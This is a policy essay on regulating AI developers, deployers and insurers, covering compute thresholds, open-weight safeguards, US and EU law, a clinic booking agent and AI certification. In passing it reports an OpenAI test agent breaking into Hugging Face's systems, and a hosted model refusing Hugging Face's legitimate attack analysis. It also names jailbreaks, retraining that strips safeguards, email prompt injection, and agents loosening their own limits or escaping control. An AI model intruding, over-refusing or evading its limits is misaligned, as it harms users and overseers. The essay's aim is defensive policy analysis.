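Any law on developers has to define which ones it covers. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. They would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

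That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Both models also did better with more computing power to work on an answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

The amount of computing used to train a model is hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. Developers also use one model to write training material for another, and it is unclear whether the first model's computing belongs in the second one's total. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

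Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think regulating uses instead would solve the problem. They argue that rules on uses, such as those in the EU's AI Act, can burden developers as much as rules on models do, because the cost of compliance puts customers off. They propose regulating large developers as companies, much as American law already does with banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. The law would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, however it trained its models.

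The rules could then cover things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how the company protects secret training methods or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the exact duties open. For now, they mainly want the government and the public to learn what risks frontier models pose. They point out that any dangerous properties will probably appear during training, when only the developer can see them.

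A spending test would have covered OpenAI whether or not o1-mini crossed a computing threshold, but it would miss a small firm that downloads a capable model and cheaply retrains it for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their proposal for risks at the frontier and say it should not be the only way to regulate AI.

### What publication takes away

In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI compared the safeguards of an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with those of a hosted one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's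 GPT-5.5 in ability, though for hacking that judgement probably rests more on GPT-5.5, since the tests on Opus 4.7 were incomplete.

These refusal rates reflect each company's choices. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more often, which would have helped on its own service and might have stopped unskilled users elsewhere. But CAISI found that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust they are.

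Hosted models also have weaknesses. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a host can respond by changing the filter for every user at once. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They were testing their employer's product, so the result needs outside confirmation.

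Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, filter content or ban users, but it can take some useful measures beforehand. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* emphasises two. One is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In a study by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training. Someone with the weights can undo most of those later defences in minutes, using a few dozen examples. The other is an audit in which testers with full access to the model retrain it to be as harmful as they can. The developer then learns what a criminal could do with the weights, and can decide against publishing them.

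Removing training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. In April 2026, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model could learn most of what it needs for cybersecurity by becoming superhuman at coding.

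A developer can also release a model in stages. According to Axios, Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them almost without restriction. Fasano and colleagues ran their tests a month later, so whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks did not hold up well.

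After publication, the developer can still take down its own download page, which may slow the spread of a model, as UK AISI notes.

### American proposals and foreign models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills before it, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

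| Bill | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Who evaluates models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Newly introduced | Independent organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

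Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained ability and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November. Schiff's bill followed on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

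The MONITOR Act would largely turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The administration reviews frontier models under a framework that it had not published by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. The Next Web reported that it did not yet appear to cover open-weight models.

None of the bills could stop a Chinese company from putting weights on a server in China, because the power to block a release works only on companies that American authorities can fine or shut down. Depending on its final wording, a bill might also keep American hosts from offering a foreign model, which would matter to people who cannot afford the hardware to run it. But anyone with the hardware could still download the model from abroad. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly discussing an executive order on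 open models, which Lambert expected to apply only to Chinese models and only to government use. Such an order would affect a model released abroad but leave criminals and private companies free to use it.

Export controls on chips can affect a foreign developer before it trains a model, but they have not kept Chinese companies from publishing models a few months behind the frontier. The lag might have been shorter without them, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

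### Thresholds and small models

Falling costs also complicate any fixed legal threshold. A threshold set in computing operations covers more developers every year, because the same number of operations gets cheaper. Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, and its sponsors responded by covering only models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability for less money, so a dangerous model eventually costs too little for a dollar threshold to cover. Lawmakers could instead set the threshold at the dangerous ability itself, but as the ability spreads, more and more people could build what the law was meant to control, which is the problem Toner described with her shrinking uranium bomb.

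*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) shows how much capability already falls below the thresholds. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests. The model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, though the best model in the collection scored only 52%. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

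Puri then estimated how much computing power scams and propaganda campaigns would need if run on models of under 30 billion parameters. He based the estimates on real cases, including an automated disinformation campaign about Brexit and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each case down into the text, images and speech an AI system would have to produce, and measured the computing needed for each on an older data-centre chip. Ten of these chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even his highest estimate for every campaign.

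Lower thresholds would not solve this, because a limit strict enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop the ordinary uses of AI that Puri measured. These included predicting protein shapes and transcribing customer service calls, and all of them took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

His figures show that the computing power is affordable, but he assumes that models of this size are good enough for the campaigns to succeed. His figures also concern fraud and disinformation, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Thresholds may still cover the first models that can help with these, since new abilities usually appear first in large models, but they offer very little protection against crimes that a small model can already help with.

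### The dispute over a ban

In July 2026 Lambert thought the US government would probably ban, or indefinitely delay, open-weight models clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) argues that this would fail unless China did the same, because criminals could easily get the banned models anyway. Legitimate users would obey the ban, as would the American companies that host open models or adapt them for customers. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could limit what open models can do, and he sees little prospect of one.

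Lambert also suspects the motives of some who favour restrictions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one) and has urged the government to act. A ban on those companies' models would protect Anthropic's business. He adds that hosted models are less secure than their owners suggest, since outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to a small group.

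The argument about China is strong against an American ban on Chinese models but weaker as a defence of American companies that want to publish their own. If an American company had a model well ahead of anything people could download, its decision to publish would determine when that ability became public, and an American law could affect that decision. Such a law would have little effect today because the best American open-weight model is nearly three months behind the best Chinese one.

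Defenders of open models also say that these models help the victims of attacks. In 2026, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with a hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. According to *when guardrails go wrong*, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead and did not have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside firm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more.

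Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers that overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Developers could make hosted models more useful to defenders by checking users' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of breaking into systems. Registration might have prevented the refusal Hugging Face met, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to someone else.

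High running costs now offer less reassurance than they did when Lambert wrote his April essay. He guessed that Mythos Preview might have about 8 trillion parameters, and that a model of that size would need around 100 top data-centre chips, costing some $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the weights. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index with only 320 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 160 GB, which would just fit on five 32 GB gaming cards, before allowing for working memory.

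*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course between a ban and unrestricted release. Developers would publish models whose risks they can manage responsibly, while governments would regulate how people use them and invest in society's ability to withstand misuse. That would preserve most of the benefits Lambert describes, but someone would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and developers in different countries may decide differently.

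### What a delay is worth

Even if a capability eventually spreads, a delay gives people time to build defences, which is why Toner values it. Lambert himself, in the Interconnects essay, called the time open models take to catch up "a total blessing". He put it at 6 to 18 months, longer than most of the recent estimates.

Much of that time would exist without any law, because rivals take a while to reproduce a new model. An upstream control is useful for the time it adds or protects. Z.ai's pause added two weeks. Protecting weights from theft could matter much more, since a thief who copied the best model on the day it was finished would eliminate the lag. This protection also takes nothing away from users of open models, so even people who oppose a ban have little reason to object.

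Controls on developers have a different purpose when the danger comes from the newest models. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI systems escaping human control or rapidly improving themselves. Either would probably happen first with the most capable models, perhaps inside a company before any release. The spread of older models does not make it harder to inspect a company that is training a new one. The strongest closed models come from American companies, which American law can regulate even though it cannot recall GLM-5.3.

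The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use and its limits on the growth of capability target this kind of danger. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If the present lag continues, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best public ones well before those measures begin.

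## The case for duties on those who deploy AI

A model that only drafts letters can do limited harm. If someone connects the same model to a payment system, a mistake or a trick can cost money. People who favour duties on deployers start from this difference. The deployer knows, or can find out, what the model will be connected to, but the developer doesn't know this for each customer.

Safety engineers have long judged a machine's safety by where and how people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it would work close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can use on them. In a factory it would mainly endanger maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard might be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

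Some standards allow engineers to assess a component before they know its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars that could be arranged in several ways, driving a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car, and a general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

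Their paper also raises a difficulty for deployer duties. Judging a system in use requires knowledge of its design, so developers do much of the analysis. A clinic that downloads a model gets billions of numbers and little information about how the developer trained it. The clinic is also unlikely to discover a flaw that every other user of the model shares. It needs the developer to test the model and explain its limits. Duties on deployers also do nothing about someone who deploys a model to hurt people.

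### One code and many regulators

Electricity was regulated by use, with building codes covering the wiring in houses and product rules covering toasters. No country put every use under a single ministry. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues that it would have been impossibly complex for a hypothetical Department of Electricity, created in 1900, to write rules for houses, telephones, toys and toasters. It says each industry's rules should likewise cover AI, with no exemptions for businesses that call themselves tech firms.

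The article contrasts electricity with nuclear power. In 1946 the United States created the Atomic Energy Commission to supervise all military and civilian uses of atomic energy. According to the article, many energy analysts blame this centralisation for the slow licensing of new power stations. But the article also mentions accidents such as Chernobyl and the public's fear of radiation, so it is hard to say how much the single agency mattered. The article dismisses the danger of AI escaping human control, one of the main worries of people who want controls on developers.

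The article is right about ministries but goes too far when it says there was no economy-wide code. American building wiring did have a single national code, which many bodies enforced. A similar arrangement for AI would have one technical code for connecting models to data and tools, and bank examiners, health inspectors and others could each apply it.

### What a wiring code for AI would contain

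The nearest thing to such a code is a framework for American bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published it in November 2026 for judging how banks use generative AI and agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or moving money. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, following a recent executive order. It suggests stricter controls where the possible consequences are worse, however simple the technology. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

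Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts that most resemble a wiring code. Before using an agent, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. All of this is optional. A code would turn such suggestions into rules that an inspector could check:

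| Rule | Electrical counterpart | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the permissions its task needs, and cap how much it can do in a day | Fuse rating | The settings of every account the agent uses |
| Provide a shut-off that staff can reach and that works even if the agent malfunctions | Main switch | Whether staff can cut the agent off while the inspector watches |
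| Keep text from outsiders away from powerful tools | Insulation | Which part of the system reads outside text, and what that part can do |
| Keep logs of what the agent read and did | Test records that power stations kept for inspectors | Whether one day's logs match the changes actually made |
| Test before first use and after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools | Inspection before connection and after alterations | Dated results that name the version tested |

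The limits have to be outside the model, just as a fuse is separate from the appliances on its circuit. For example, a calendar program can enforce a limit of ten cancellations a day by rejecting the eleventh, whereas a model told to stop at ten may not follow the instruction.

The insulation rule is needed because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Someone can write an instruction into an email, and the model may carry it out as if it came from the model's owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Training makes it less likely, but deployers can't count on that to prevent it every time.

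### The code at a small clinic

Suppose a clinic with four doctors gets 80 emails a day, half of them about appointments. It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a computer in the office, so no outside AI company sees patients' messages. It then connects the model to its mailbox and calendar.

The agent may read the inbox, see free slots, book or cancel appointments, and send a few standard replies. It can't open medical records, take payments or read the doctors' own mail. The calendar accepts at most 60 bookings and 10 cancellations a day from the agent's account, then blocks the account until a staff member has checked it. If someone tricks the agent into trying to cancel every appointment, only ten patients lose theirs.

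To protect the calendar, the clinic splits the system in two. One part uses the model to read each email, but it has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the patient's name, date of birth and preferred day, and whether the patient wants to book or cancel. Ordinary software then checks the form against the list of registered patients, makes the booking and sends the reply. This software never receives the text of the email. A malicious email could still put a wrong date on the form, but it couldn't make the agent forward the whole inbox to a stranger, because the part that reads email can't send email.

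The receptionist can disable the agent's accounts from the front desk. This is safer than closing the program, since a second copy might be running elsewhere. The clinic also needs a way to keep working after the shut-off, such as taking bookings by phone. Staff can then use the logs to find which appointments to check and restore. The logs contain health information, so the clinic has to protect and eventually delete them.

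An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. If a patient describes chest pains and asks for an appointment next week, an agent working exactly as its designers intended would offer one. Anyone at the clinic's front desk would know that the inbox receives such messages, but the developer couldn't have known. The clinic therefore wants the agent to send urgent messages straight to a nurse, and tests this on old emails with the names removed.

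Passing a test like this is limited evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose the agent handles 20 urgent emails correctly. An agent with a 14% failure rate would do the same about one time in 20, so the clinic can't confidently rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 correct answers in a row. Both figures assume that future emails will resemble those in the test. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until one version works, so the clinic has to rely more on insulation and limits than on tests to protect against attacks.

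A downloaded model has one advantage, which is that it changes only when the clinic changes it. The operator of a hosted model can replace it without the clinic noticing, and the old test results would no longer apply. But if researchers discover a flaw, nobody repairs the downloaded copy. The clinic's own additions may be a bigger problem than either. If the clinic later lets the agent renew prescriptions, it should repeat the tests, because the earlier ones didn't cover that task.

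### The EU's deployer duties

The EU's AI Act already divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have one developed, and supply or use it under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work, and most of their duties concern high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, and high-risk purposes include judging loan applicants and selecting job candidates.

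The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system at work, and deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

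These duties cover logs and suspension fairly well. They do not directly require narrow permissions or the separation of untrusted text, so those depend on what the provider puts in its instructions. If a clinic built its own high-risk system, it would write those instructions itself.

Public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They describe who might be affected, what could go wrong and what they would do about it, and send the results to the authority. They don't have to wait for approval before using the system.

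A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25 (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Booking appointments is probably not high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage. If the clinic let its agent decide which patients need urgent care, the clinic might have to meet a provider's much heavier duties.

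The original provider must then help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid this duty. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties under the Act.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

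### American banks

Banks have managed the risks of mathematical models for much longer than they have used AI agents. American regulators issued their best-known guidance on the subject, SR 11-7, in 2011, and people still cite it as an example for AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in April 2026.

The new version of the guidance still requires a bank to manage the risks of a model even when it bought the model from someone else. Similar models can carry different risks at different banks, and even an accurate model can be dangerous if a bank misuses it. A bank would normally validate a model before first use and then compare its estimates with what happens. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical examination of the model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. If a vendor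 keeps its code secret, the bank can still test how well the product works.

But this guidance is not binding. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced it to national banks, states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's November framework covers those, but it sets no enforceable requirements either.

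Banks are inspected regularly, whereas the clinic has no examiner who asks about its booking agent. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A bank probably takes an examiner's questions seriously even without a specific rule behind them.

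### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law, signed in May 2026, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care.

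*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of the deployer's duties under Colorado's new AI law. A deployer must tell people before it uses automated decision technology to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language, say what part the system played, and tell the person how to ask for human review. People can also have wrong data corrected. The state attorney general enforces the law, and individuals can't sue under it. Until 2030, deployers get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

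Lawmakers removed several duties from the earlier version, including the impact assessment (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), which was the duty most like an inspection.

The date when Colorado will start enforcing the law is uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI challenged the earlier version in court. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both Colorado's law and California's new rules on automated decisions.

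The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. It has an interest in delay, but it is right that deployers can't easily prepare for rules that will be published only shortly before they take effect.

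Connecticut's law is narrower on this point. According to Mills, formal layoff notices there have had to disclose since October whether AI was involved.

These laws mainly protect people from unexplained or unfair decisions. A company could give every notice that Colorado requires and still connect its inbox directly to its payment system.

### Who counts as the installer

An electrical inspector can usually find out who wired a building, but it may be harder to find out who built an AI system. A clinic's system might come from a software company that sells finished booking agents, a consultant, the clinic's part-time technician or a receptionist who followed an online guide. The AI Act's closest term for these builders is "downstream provider", the provider of a system with a model built into it. A consultant who builds a system for the clinic may not qualify, because the clinic becomes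 the provider if it puts the system into service under its own name.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and the companies that supply the parts. Open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A small clinic seems unlikely to be able to negotiate an agreement with a foreign developer whose model it downloaded for free.

The existing credentials are voluntary. Organisations can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, and individuals can take the AI Governance Professional exam, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, launched in 2024. Both mostly cover policies, responsibilities and law, and neither shows that the holder can stop instructions hidden in an email from reaching a calendar.

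The EU has weakened the AI Act's requirement on staff competence. The Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to support the development of that literacy, and the Act now states that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

Two surveys show how organisations staff their AI work, but not whether anyone there can configure an agent safely. In 2025 the IAPP and Credo AI surveyed more than 670 professionals in 45 countries. About 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, but roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. IBM found that 26% of the companies it surveyed had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years before.

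A 2026 survey by Sinch, which sells customer-communication services, asked 2,527 business decision-makers about AI agents that deal with customers. Of the organisations running such agents, 74% had at some point shut one down or rolled it back, so most of these deployers have needed a way to do so. The figure was 81% among those with the most developed governance, perhaps because better monitoring revealed more failures or because these organisations attempted riskier projects.

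A licence for installers makes sense when the work takes skill and a particular person does it. Installing a model can take only a few commands, and a coding agent can write the software that connects it to a mailbox. A law that required a licence for each connection would cover a vast number of hobbyists and office workers, and inspectors would never hear of most of these people.

A narrower rule could require a qualified person to sign off on a few dangerous connections, such as those to payment systems, medical records and industrial controls. The signature would be required whether a consultant, a receptionist or an AI agent had set up the connection. The signer would check the limits and the test results, and would lose their qualification if they approved work without looking at it. Most small deployers would probably do better to buy a finished design that specialists had already tested,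 since a thousand clinics could then share the cost.

Coding agents might make compliance easier. An agent that writes the connection could apply narrow permissions and keep logs by default, which a hurried technician might not do. But someone other than the agent should control the accounts that enforce those limits, because an agent that can install itself could also loosen its own restrictions.

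### Who could refuse supply

Several kinds of company could refuse to serve an unsafe AI system, as a power company refuses to connect an unapproved building. However, each company controls only part of what the system needs.

A company that offers a hosted model is most like the power company, because the customer depends on it for every answer. It could require proof of an inspection before it lets a customer's agent use powerful tools, and cut the customer off later if something goes wrong. Cloud companies that rent out computers could set similar conditions, although they often can't tell what a customer is running without looking at private data. Competition weakens the leverage of both kinds of company. A building usually has only one or two possible power suppliers, but many hosts around the world can offer the same open-weight model, so a careless customer can leave a host that requires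 an inspection for one that doesn't. A national law could bind all the hosts in one country but would be hard to enforce against those abroad.

App stores can reject an application that lacks a safety mark. This could work well on phones, where many people install software only from a store, but less well on office computers and servers, which get programs from many other places. Payment firms could refuse to handle subscriptions for AI services that ignore the code, much as card companies already require shops to meet a security standard. They could also refuse payments that an unapproved agent starts.

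None of these companies can switch off the clinic's model. A power company can always turn off a customer's lamp by cutting the current, but a model's weights only have to be delivered once. After that, the model needs only a computer and ordinary electricity, and the power company can't tell from the meter what the computer is doing.

But the clinic's agent also needs a mailbox and a calendar, and other companies probably run those. An email provider could require an agent to register and accept narrow permissions before it reads any messages. Without the mailbox, the model would still run, but it would have no appointments to book. This puts the control on the model's connections instead of in the model, so it works whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

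Deployers could get around this too. A clinic can run its own mail server, or give the agent a receptionist's password and let it click through the screens as a person would, so that the email provider sees only an ordinary user. The provider also has little to gain from turning away a paying customer. Banks have a better reason to refuse, because they often bear part of the loss from fraudulent payments.

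## The case for certifiers and insurers as enforcers

Like banks, insurers have a reason to turn away unsafe AI systems, because they pay when something goes wrong. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that this incentive will lead insurers to make AI safer, as it once led them to make buildings safer. All three have a stake in the argument, because Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, and Trout consults for it.

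Insurers want businesses to adopt AI, since every new use is something to insure. They also need to know how risky each customer is, because an insurer that underestimates the risk pays out more than it collects, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a rival. Trout and colleagues therefore expect insurers to pay for standards, audits and safety research.

Trout and colleagues offer several precedents for insurers promoting safety. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia, a city of tightly packed wooden houses, and it encouraged people to build in brick. Fire insurers later paid for Underwriters Laboratories. In 1959 car insurers set up an institute that rated how well cars protected people in a crash and lobbied for airbags. Trout and colleagues say its work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century, though it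 opened more than halfway through the century.

Their best example from AI concerns copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Smaller companies bought insurance to make their own promises believable, because they couldn't win large customers without it. To get the insurance, they needed safeguards.

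Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. An insurer can leave the customer to pay part of each loss, charge more for riskier behaviour, monitor the customer or refuse cover. LawAI adds that cyber insurance underwriters examine a company's security at length before they agree to insure the company. Trout also cites critics who found insurers that did little of this, or that underpriced risks to win business.

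### From standard to claim and back

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. Insurance would improve the agent's safety through a repeating cycle that starts with a written standard. The standard has to be specific enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict, so a rule might read "limit the total refunds the agent can issue in a day" rather than "use AI responsibly." Whoever writes the standard also needs some reason to think each rule prevents losses.

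An auditor then checks the agent against the standard. For a refund agent, this includes trying to make it pay a stranger or exceed its refund limit. The auditor needs access to the agent with the tools and permissions it will have when customers use it, because testing the model alone would not reveal a badly set limit.

The insurer uses the result to set a premium. Suppose it believes that a daily limit cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 4% to 1%. Its expected claims fall from $20,000 a year to $5,000 per shop, so it can offer shops with the limit a discount of up to $15,000. But the insurer would need data from many customers to learn those percentages from experience. With 100 shops in each group, it should expect about four losses a year among shops without the limit and one among shops with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 shops in each group, it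 should expect about 40 and 10, a difference much less likely to be chance.

Insurers do not have this kind of record for AI agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats better data on losses as a prerequisite for its other recommendations. Weil (2026), a law professor, replies in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers have never waited for such data. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and needed only a price they were willing to commit to. Weil would have insurers charge extra when a system is hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for openness. Prices based on judgement can get a market started, but they provide little evidence of what each safeguard is worth.

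When the shop makes a claim, the insurer needs logs to find out what the agent did and whether the policy covers it. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), recommends recording what an agent read, which tools it used and with whose permission. It advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. If the shop had switched off a safeguard that the policy required, the insurer might refuse to pay. That possibility gives the shop a reason to keep the safeguard on, but also a reason to hide information.

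Finally, the people who write the standard have to learn from insurance claims. AIUC proposes that companies classify incidents, including near misses, in a common way, by what failed, what harm followed and how long it took anyone to notice. Near misses are useful when there are few actual losses to study. Insurers would have to share some of this data with competitors, who could then price the same risks without having paid the claims.

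Feedback from claims to standards may also be too slow. AIUC reviews its standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), but a disputed liability claim can take years to settle. For now, the revisions are probably based more on security research and tests than on claims.

### What an AI certificate covers

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, draws on the US government's voluntary AI risk framework, the EU's AI Act and a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, according to Fortune (2025). The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, some of them optional. Several would fit easily into the wiring code for AI sketched earlier, such as the mandatory ones that the company limit the agent's access to data, restrict its tools and keep logs. But the requirement closest to a main switch, a way for people to intervene while the agent is running, is optional.

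An outside auditor checks the company's policies and settings, and AIUC itself attacks the running agent. AIUC's targets include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools, according to Schellman, the first accredited auditor. The standard requires third-party tests at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's remit, hallucinations, misuse of tools and any other risks the company has identified. AIUC reviews the evidence before issuing the certificate, and the full audit is repeated each year.

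The requirements on misuse are looser. A company must "implement or document guardrails" against attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that companies can meet some requirements of this kind with documents alone, and advises buyers to ask what testing supports the documents.

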